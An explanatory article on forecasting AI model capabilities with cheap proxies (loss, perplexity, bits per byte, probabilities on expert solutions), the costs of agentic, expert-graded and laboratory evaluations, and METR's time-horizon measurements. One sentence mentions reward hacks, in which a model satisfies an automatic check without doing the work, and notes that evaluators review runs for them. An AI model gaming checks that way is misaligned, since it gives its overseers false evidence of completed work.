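# Forecasting AI capabilities without running the full evaluation: expert solutions and other cheap proxies

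## Background: models, benchmarks and what a forecast predicts

Capability forecasting means estimating how well an AI model will do at some kind of work before anyone has fully measured it. The usual measurement is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks cost little to run, but some of the most informative need qualified people to judge the answers, long hours of computing, or a laboratory. Researchers therefore look for proxies, which are cheap measurements that predict the result of an expensive evaluation. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the proxies rely on these models' basic operation, which is predicting text.

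### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. For any stretch of text, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over "a", "located" and thousands of other tokens.

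A forward pass is one run of text through the model, which produces these distributions without generating new text. When the text already exists, a single pass gives the distribution at every position. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter per token. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 20 trillion operations for a text of 1,000 tokens, which a modern AI chip can do in well under a second.

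Generating an answer is slower than processing existing text. The model computes a probability distribution over the next token, software draws one token from it and adds that token to the text, and the step repeats. The arithmetic per token is about the same, but each token has to wait for the one before it, and a model that reasons at length may write tens of thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer. Evaluators also usually want several attempts per task, and a person or an automated grader has to judge them.

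Developers build these models in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early version of this sequence, in which post-training meant reinforcement learning from people's ratings of answers. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The software through which a model calls tools and acts in an environment is called a harness. According to Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

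The distinction matters because a measurement on a base model misses whatever post-training adds. In 2023 that could be very little. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after post-training. Post-training added more to later models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's base models barely improved at predicting text in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

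### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave those three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each probability $p$ converts into a cost of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the tokens cost 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average, 2 bits, is the loss, or in full the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the model's probability for token $i$ given all the tokens before it. A lower loss is better, and a model that put probability 1 on every token that occurred would have a loss of zero. Many papers use the natural logarithm, which gives the loss in nats instead of bits; 2 bits is about 1.39 nats.

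Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, which is 4 here. A model that guessed among four equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. Because each number determines the other, researchers treat them as one measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also treats them this way and proposes the measurement as a common yardstick for AI developers. "Log-perplexity" on a chart is the loss.

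Averaging per token causes trouble when two models cut text differently. Say the three tokens above cover 12 bytes, a byte being about one letter of English. A second model's tokenizer cuts the same 12 bytes into six tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit and its perplexity is 2, so it looks far better than the first model, yet both spent 6 bits on the same text. Bits per byte (BPB) puts this right by dividing the total bits by the length of the text: 6 / 12 = 0.5 for both models. With the loss in nats and $B$ for the number of bytes, *Byte Language Models* (2026) writes it as

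$$\text{BPB} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

which is tokens per byte times bits per token. The byte count has to come from the original text, as *TokEval* (2026), a test suite for tokenizers, specifies. If it came from the text that each tokenizer reconstructs, two models with identical total costs could get different scores.

BPB depends on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, using models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A tokenizer-independent measure would score all such models alike, but a larger vocabulary raises the bits per token and lowers the tokens per byte, and the two changes do not cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gives these models the best BPB. Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined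 85 trained versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers. BPB on the worked answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, had a correlation of only −0.30 with the models' scores, where a perfect proxy would come close to −1. Those scores differed by not much more than the noise between repeated runs, so the result is mainly a warning about close comparisons across tokenizers, and BPB could still separate a weak model from a strong one.

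### From attempts to a score

A benchmark needs a way to decide whether an answer is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a coding benchmark that uses a verifier, meaning an automatic check. Each of its 164 hand-written problems asks for one Python function and comes with an average of 7.7 software tests. The evaluators run the model's code in a sealed-off environment and count it as correct if it passes all of that problem's tests.

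Because software draws tokens at random, the same model can fail a problem once and solve it on the next try. The usual score is therefore pass@K, the share of tasks for which at least one of K attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. To estimate pass@K they drew a larger number of attempts $n$ on each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

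$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that K attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and K = 3, it is 56/120, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The simpler formula 1 − 0.8³ gives 0.49, and its estimates are too low on average.

A HumanEval problem also has a reference solution, a worked answer written by a human expert or, on some other benchmarks, by a strong model. Chen and colleagues argued against grading programs by their resemblance to it, because many different programs can do the same job and a standard measure of textual overlap often rated broken programs above working ones. Researchers can instead run the reference solution through another model in a forward pass and record how probable that model made each token, without generating an answer or running a verifier. *Forecasting Downstream Performance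 of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) builds its proxies this way. The objection still partly applies, since a model that would solve the task another way may give the reference solution a low probability.

Writing one short function is a small task by current standards. In an agentic evaluation, a model uses tools over many steps to do something larger, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large codebase, and the score depends on the harness as well as the model. An expert-graded evaluation has no verifier, so qualified people have to judge the answers.

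### Judging a proxy

There are two common ways to check a proxy against the real result, and they can lead to different conclusions. The following example uses five invented models, with their true scores on the full evaluation and the scores predicted by two invented proxies, X and Y.

| Model | True score | Proxy X | Proxy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 64 | 44 | 59 |
| Birch | 61 | 39 | 60 |
| Cedar | 59 | 40 | 62 |
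| Dogwood | 56 | 35 | 55 |
| Elm | 52 | 30 | 57 |

The Spearman correlation, ρ, compares only the order. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and without ties the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the gap between a model's two ranks. Proxy X swaps Birch and Cedar and gets everything else in order, so the squared gaps add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. Proxy Y puts Cedar first, Alder third and Elm above Dogwood. Its squared gaps add up to 10, for a ρ of 0.5.

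Mean absolute error averages the size of the misses and ignores order. Y is off by 3 points on average and X by 20.8. X is still the better choice for picking the best model, but not for finding out whether any model scores above 50, because it predicts scores below 50 for all five models and all five score above it. A small sample can also make a proxy look better than it is. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 5 of those give a ρ of 0.9 or more, so a random order would match or beat X's ρ about one time in 24.

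### Three problems called forecasting

People use the word "forecasting" for at least three different problems. One is predicting how several existing models will rank on a test that nobody has run on them. The forecaster can examine the models and needs to predict only their order. This is hard because the models may come from different companies and differ in tokenizer, training data and post-training all at once.

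A developer in the middle of a training run wants to know how good the model will be when it is finished. The forecaster extends a curve from the results of early checkpoints, or of smaller models the developer trained in the same way. Loss is most useful for this kind of forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities, even when they differ in size or architecture, as long as the pretraining data are the same. That condition usually holds within one developer's run but almost never across rival companies' models.

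Then there is the question that interests governments and the public, what frontier models will be able to do in a year or two. No such model exists to run, and nobody knows yet what data or methods will go into it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, give an idea of how a trend can mislead. They plotted the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 it fell by about 0.022 a year, and from February 2026 by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the old line at the start of 2026 would have been badly wrong, although each measurement along it may have been perfectly good. (The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the bend is an artifact of measurement; Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but notes that the set of code is small.)

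A proxy that works for one of these problems may fail at another. Patel and colleagues tested 80 related proxies for ranking existing models, choosing training data and extrapolating a single run, and a different one was best for each purpose.

### Scaling laws and the GPT-4 prediction

Modern hopes of forecasting capabilities go back to 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute used in training. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts the loss by only about 11%. But this relationship held over many orders of magnitude, which suggested that a developer could train small models and use their losses to predict the loss of a large one.

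OpenAI did so with GPT-4, as its 2023 report describes, and then went a step further, from loss to a coding score. Before training had finished, it registered predictions of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, working from models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula was

$$-\mathrm{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $P$ is a set of problems, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the smaller models (this $k$ has nothing to do with the K of pass@K). OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that the others came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short on the easiest. The method needed problems that every smaller model could solve at least once in a large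 number of tries, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It forecast improvement at things the small models could already occasionally do, and could not have foreseen an ability that they lacked altogether.

Later tests on public models were less encouraging. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a similar curve to the GSM8K scores of the Pythia models, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their forecasts from compute became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably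 as loss fell. On the other 28, it jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse.

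## Why some frontier evaluations are expensive or inaccessible

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PACE* that running HumanEval on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, costs 0.4 cents a problem, or about 66 cents for all 164 problems. The benchmark's software tests already exist, and anyone with access to the model can run them. Evaluations of longer or less clearly defined work cost far more, and some can be run only by the organizations that built them.

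A frontier evaluation has up to five parts. Someone has to write and check the tasks. The model needs an environment to work in, such as a real laboratory or a copy of a code repository with its dependencies. During the agent run, the model works on a task through its harness. A grader, which can be a program or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. Evaluators who want to compare the model with people also need a human baseline, a record of how people did on the same tasks.

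Outsiders can lack any part of an evaluation, and sometimes access to the model too. Some of the nonprofit evaluator METR's tasks are private, so to test an open model it has to find a hosting company that keeps no data, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the loss of public access to some models as one reason. Outsiders can't always reuse other people's runs either, because for many major agentic benchmarks the records of which model solved which task are not public, as *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) notes.

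### What an agent run costs

Song and colleagues predict agentic scores from cheaper benchmarks. To find out how much cheaper those benchmarks were, they estimated the cost per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 4 agentic benchmarks and 19 static ones, where the model just answers a question. Multiplying that cost by the number of tasks gives the cost of running each benchmark once.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Cost per task | One full pass |
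|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in Python repositories | 500 | $1.19 | $595 |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that reproduce bugs | 430 | $0.98 | $421 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs in software with visual output | 102 | $1.89 | $193 |
| GAIA | Research questions that need tools | 165 | $0.38 | $63 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 28,084 | $0.006 | $169 |
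| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 2,384 | $0.009 | $21 |
| HumanEval | Writing one function | 164 | $0.004 | $0.66 |

Twelve of the 19 static benchmarks cost less than a cent per question. A task in SWE-bench Verified costs about 130 times as much as a GPQA question and 300 times as much as a HumanEval problem. A static benchmark can still be expensive if it has enough questions. MMLU, for example, costs more in total than GAIA.

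Agent runs are expensive partly because the harness resends the task, the earlier actions and all the tool outputs to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step run leaves a record of 100,000 tokens, but the model processes about 2.5 million in total. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, which reduces the extra cost but doesn't eliminate it.

The $595 for SWE-bench Verified is somewhat above the $350 to $500 that Ge and colleagues give for an average run of the whole benchmark. They attribute their figure, which works out to 70 cents to $1 a task, to the benchmark's creators. The two estimates agree about as well as one could expect, since the price depends on the model and the harness. Both are for one attempt per task. METR makes six attempts at each task in its own suite, and at that rate SWE-bench Verified would cost about $3,570 per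 model.

A large company can easily pay that, but the labor and the delay are harder to avoid. Song and colleagues rate the setup effort as high for all four agentic benchmarks, because evaluators have to build working environments, and as low for most static ones, which need only calls to the model. METR's evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 runs, which in theory could finish in a day, but METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to choose a harness and fix any spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then have to restart some runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards they look for reward hacks, in which the model satisfies the automatic check without doing the work, and several people review the suspicious cases.

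Even automatic graders need human attention because their tests can be faulty. Ge and colleagues describe software tests that check for behavior not mentioned in the task description, and others that accept incomplete solutions. They cite research that found such faults caused errors of up to 100% in agents' measured performance on widely used benchmarks.

### Timing human experts

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program for AI chips run faster. For a human baseline, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, a total of 568 hours of skilled work. The experts made measurable progress in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. The eight-hour limit made the cost predictable, but it also meant that the baseline measured how much progress an expert makes in a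 working day and could not show how long a harder problem takes to finish.

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time human experts need. To measure those times, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people finish in 4 and 9 hours, the task counts as 6 hours long.

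A third person who gave up after 12 hours would not affect that number, although the failure suggests that the task is harder than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. Some tasks had no successful human attempt, and METR had assigned them a time by other means.

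Noise in the human times may bias horizons in the opposite direction. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this noise flattens the fitted curve of success against task length. For a model that solves most of the suite, the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. One correction would cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The estimated rate of improvement is more robust. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but cautioned that METR may have used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which the available data could not settle.

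More attempts per task would reduce the noise, but the total hours rise with the length of the tasks. Two attempts at each of 50 week-long tasks would take 4,000 hours, seven times as many as RE-Bench, even if everyone succeeded.

### Paying professionals to write and judge

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, including nursing, law, journalism and engineering. To build it, OpenAI recruited at least five professionals for each occupation, or at least 220 in total. Applicants needed at least four years of experience and had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% were accepted, and those accepted had 14 years of experience on average.

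These professionals turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck, a legal memo or a spreadsheet. A typical task represents about seven hours of work, and the longest take weeks. Before any model attempted the tasks, human reviewers checked each one five times on average, for a total of about 6,600 reviews.

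Grading then has to be repeated for every new model. A legal memo can't be checked with automated tests as software can, so OpenAI showed experts in the same occupation a request and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, at least one of them by a human professional, and asked them to rank the work. For each of 220 tasks, the model produced three answers and three experts judged each one, which made 1,980 comparisons per model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average. Grading one model therefore took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, about a full-time working year.

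They value an expert's first review of a task, which took 109 minutes on average, at $86, based on median wages for the occupation. At that hourly rate, 1,980 one-hour comparisons would cost about $94,000. This is probably an underestimate, because experienced professionals earn more than the median. GPT-5 could produce an answer for less than a dollar, far less than the cost of judging it.

Using fewer graders for GDPval would save money but make the results noisier. Two experts who judged the same answer agreed 71% of the time, on a scale where a tie counts as half a win. OpenAI has made 220 tasks public and offers an automatic grader for them, but it still recommends human experts. The other 1,100 tasks remain private. Despite its cost, GDPval covers only self-contained work on a computer, which excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data or communication with other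 people.

### When the evaluation needs a laboratory

Benchmarks measure only indirectly what people can do with AI's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners carry out the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and language models (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants worked alone on five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories commonly use.

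The trial ran for eight weeks, from June 26 to August 22, 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended 37 of them on average, so the trial took over 22,000 hours of their time. It also needed a biosafety laboratory, approval from an ethics board, and staff who could collect and test samples without revealing which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues reported their results on February 18, 2026. Their participants had started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. They got access to GPT-5 only on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the study ended. By the time the paper came out, METR had published measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Faster analysis would have narrowed the gap, but the eight weeks that beginners spent learning to grow cells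 could not have been shortened much.

In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without. These figures reflect four successes in one group and five in the other, too few to tell much about whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

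In effect, the trial also tested written biology benchmarks as a proxy. Hong and colleagues had picked models that scored well on these benchmarks, some of which are cheap to run, but the models did not provide a large benefit in the lab. A forecaster relying on the benchmarks alone would probably have expected a bigger effect. Novices may ask worse questions than the experts who write benchmarks, and may not recognize a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text can.

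### When every model scores near zero

Spending more on an evaluation does not always make it informative. If the tasks are far too hard for the models, the scores cluster near zero, which is called a floor effect. Patel and colleagues justify their proxies partly on the grounds that small models and early checkpoints can have indistinguishable accuracies on hard reasoning tasks, which leaves a forecaster no ranking to learn from.

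Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and one model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of them while another has a 1% chance. The second model is ten times as likely to solve any given task, but it will score zero in 37% of runs and the first will score zero in 90%, so the evaluator will often see two zeros. Repeated attempts can separate the models in principle, but at $1.19 an attempt, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries costs an average of $1,190 per success.

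In agentic evaluations, base models may also never produce a tool call that the harness can execute, no matter how many attempts they get. METR left GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of its January 2026 update partly because they would have needed major changes to the software that handles tool calls. Developers face the same problem when they want to predict early in pretraining how good an agent the finished model will be, because the evaluation requires training that the model has not yet had.

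One remedy is to measure something that changes before the final result does. In the laboratory trial, so few people finished the work that the completion rates were nearly useless, but Hong and colleagues also divided the work into smaller steps. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, which the completion rates did not show. A reference solution can provide similar detail, because even a model that cannot solve the task assigns some probability to every token in the solution.

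### When the best models solve nearly everything

A test can also be too easy, and then it no longer puts an upper limit on what a model can do. This is a ceiling effect, and METR's time-horizon suite ran into it in 2026. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $P$ is one half. To locate that point well, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it.

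If a suite's ten longest tasks take 16 hours each and $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 32-hour horizon would solve about 6.7 of them on average, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would solve 8. Chance alone moves these counts by more than one task in either direction, so two models whose horizons differ by a factor of two could easily get the same score. Running the same tasks more times would help only up to a point, because models tend to succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed another third.

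In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote shortly after joining METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated task suite. The suite had few very long tasks, and their human completion times were more often guessed than measured. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

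Most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to find longer ones. On November 20 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examine public models on abilities relevant to AI research. They also state in the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. One open-ended task required models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who judged the results found none of them useful.

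Making a suite harder with longer or open-ended tasks brings back an earlier expense. Longer tasks need longer human baselines, or rougher estimates in their place, and open-ended tasks need expert graders. The harder suite may also not stay hard for long. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models can now complete tasks of about a work week and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, models would reach a 50% success rate on tasks four times as long in about seven months. That is less time than passed between the start of the laboratory trial and its publication.

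### Matching proxies to the missing parts

Most proxies replace only one or two parts of an evaluation, so the choice depends on which part the forecaster lacks.

| Missing part | Where the problem arises | What can stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert graders | GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model | A model grader |
| Environment or automatic check | Private test setups; tasks that have a worked answer but no way to run an attempt | The model's predictions on written expert solutions |
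| Agent runs | Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified | The model's predictions on recorded agent runs, or its scores on cheaper benchmarks |
| Time or money for a complete evaluation | Large suites with several attempts per task | Partial runs, or a well-chosen subset of tasks |
| Laboratory | The trial with 153 novices | Written benchmarks, which may overstate practical benefit |
| Timed human baseline | Tasks that take weeks, or that no contractor finished | Expert estimates of the time needed |
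| Successes to count | Base models, small models and early checkpoints | Loss on general text, or predictions on written expert solutions |
| Tasks hard enough for the best models | METR's suite in early 2026 | A common scale fitted to many benchmarks, as long as some of them are still unsolved |

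## Loss on general text as a predictor of capability

Measuring how well a model predicts held-out text, meaning text it did not see in training, takes less work and computation than any other way of estimating what the model can do. In this section, the text is also unrelated to any particular test. An evaluator needs only a large collection of such text and access to the model's token probabilities, with no tasks, graders or working environment. A collection of 100 million characters is about 25 million tokens, which a model with 10 billion parameters can process in less than an hour on one modern AI chip. The method also gives a usable number for models too weak to solve a single benchmark task.

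Loss on general text is the least specific of the proxies. Two models with the same loss may differ in how well they write legal memos or fix bugs. How well the loss predicts ability at other tasks depends on how closely that ability correlates with general ability at predicting text.

### Compression and benchmark scores

Researchers often describe loss as a measure of compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits, by giving short codes to tokens with high predicted probability and long codes to the rest. For a long text, the total length of the codes nearly equals the model's total loss in bits, so a model with lower loss produces a smaller file. The idea that good compression requires intelligence is older than language models. A program has to find regularities in data to compress it well, and finding regularities is also a large part of learning and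 reasoning.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested this idea on 31 public models from developers including Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They collected web pages, code from GitHub and mathematics papers, with roughly 100 to 130 million characters of each. All the text was from June to October 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured each model's bits per character, which for English text is almost the same as BPB. They gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, because a model predicts better with more of the preceding text. They compared the results with average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

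In each of the three areas, the Pearson correlation between bits per character and the average score was about −0.95. The Pearson correlation measures how close a set of points lies to a straight line, with −1 for a perfect downward line. A correlation of −0.95 means that a straight line accounted for about 90% (0.95 squared) of the variation in the models' scores. Earlier researchers had found similar patterns within a single family of models, but Huang and colleagues' result is stronger because their models differed in size, tokenizer, architecture and training data.

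Huang and colleagues used some specialized text, comparing coding scores with loss on code and math scores with loss on math papers, because a model can compress one kind of text well and another badly. They left out models too weak to have meaningful scores. They also tested only base models, partly because of a common belief that models acquire their intelligence in pretraining and that it changes little afterwards. This belief fitted the evidence at the time, including OpenAI's finding that post-training had hardly changed GPT-4's exam results, but it soon stopped being true.

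The straight-line fit did not replicate well in coding. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison with newer coding models on the same three coding benchmarks and at first found no clear relationship. They suspected that the scores were unreliable. Base models often answer in the wrong format or return placeholders instead of code, and some developers mix benchmark-style exercises into the pretraining data, which inflates scores.

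To compare the models fairly, Xuyang and colleagues gave each one a short round of training on 4,995 examples, drawn from sources the models had probably already seen. The training taught them the expected format and stopped once nearly all their answers contained usable code. StarCoder2-3B, a small model, returned 136 empty answers on one benchmark before this training and 1 afterwards. The researchers also used a wider set of coding tasks, including explanation and repair, and new test text from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024.

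The relationship reappeared when the score was replaced by its logarithm, with a Pearson correlation of −0.956. Equal reductions in bits per character multiplied the score by a constant factor instead of adding a constant number of points. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier result looked linear because a curve like this is hard to tell from a straight line over a narrow range. A straight line fitted to weaker models would underestimate the score of a much stronger one, possibly by a lot. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because no model can score above 100%.

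### When equal loss means equal ability

Loss on general text tracks capability most closely when the models share their training data. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, that held even for models with different tokenizers. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found something similar for models trained with different strategies for expanding the pretraining data. Average accuracy on five language benchmarks, plotted against BPB on held-out text, fell on a single curve for every strategy and model size.

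The same test covered GSM8K, HumanEval and a trivia benchmark, but small models score close to zero on these, so the researchers measured BPB on the correct answers instead of accuracy. These results show that one kind of loss predicts another, but they don't show how many problems the models would have solved.

Older evidence supports this. Patel and colleagues cite a 2023 study of OPT, a family of models from Meta, in which perplexity predicted results on 74 tasks better than model size or training compute did. They also cite research on abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Many of these turned out to depend on loss, appearing once a model's loss fell below a certain threshold.

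Loss predicts capability less reliably when models don't share training data. In Patel and colleagues' tests, loss on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, was a weak predictor of how existing models from different developers ranked. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites earlier findings that a lower pretraining loss sometimes brings no improvement on later tasks and can come with worse results. A model may reduce its loss by learning patterns that are common in the text but useless for the task.

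### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI has given loss special weight for years. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote members of the team that built that model. They considered the company's own codebase their best held-out text because they knew it had never been public, and they joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code). One also said that lower test loss meant greater intelligence in ways that were hard to pin down.

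OpenAI first published these measurements on November 22, 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI methods only make use of intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. He acknowledges that the numbers help competitors judge OpenAI's progress more accurately, but he released them because he wants developers to use loss as a shared measure when they decide how fast to proceed.

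The test set is a fixed sample of the company's code. OpenAI's chart gives the loss in nats, which is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. A loss of 0.91 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is $e^{-0.91}$, or about 40%.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
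| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model tied to new results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in Pachocki's forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

The differences look small for models so far apart in ability because much of any program is easy to predict. Even GPT-3.5 probably got most of the easy tokens right, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, so the improvement has to come largely from the harder tokens, where the model needs to work out what the code is for.

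*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. His forecast concerns models that reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The date is an extrapolation that depends heavily on which part of the curve is extended. Going from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at OpenAI's pace since February 2026, but around three years at the earlier pace.

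A model's abilities at a loss of 0.70 are harder to predict, because no formula connects that loss with research ability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If abilities have thresholds, a forecaster can find them only by watching models cross them, and none of OpenAI's published models has yet reached this range.

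### The bend in early 2026

Both rates come from the METR analysis that found the sevenfold acceleration. In it, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses. OpenAI published losses for 13 models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased internal one. With so few points, the estimate depends on how the trend is fitted. METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

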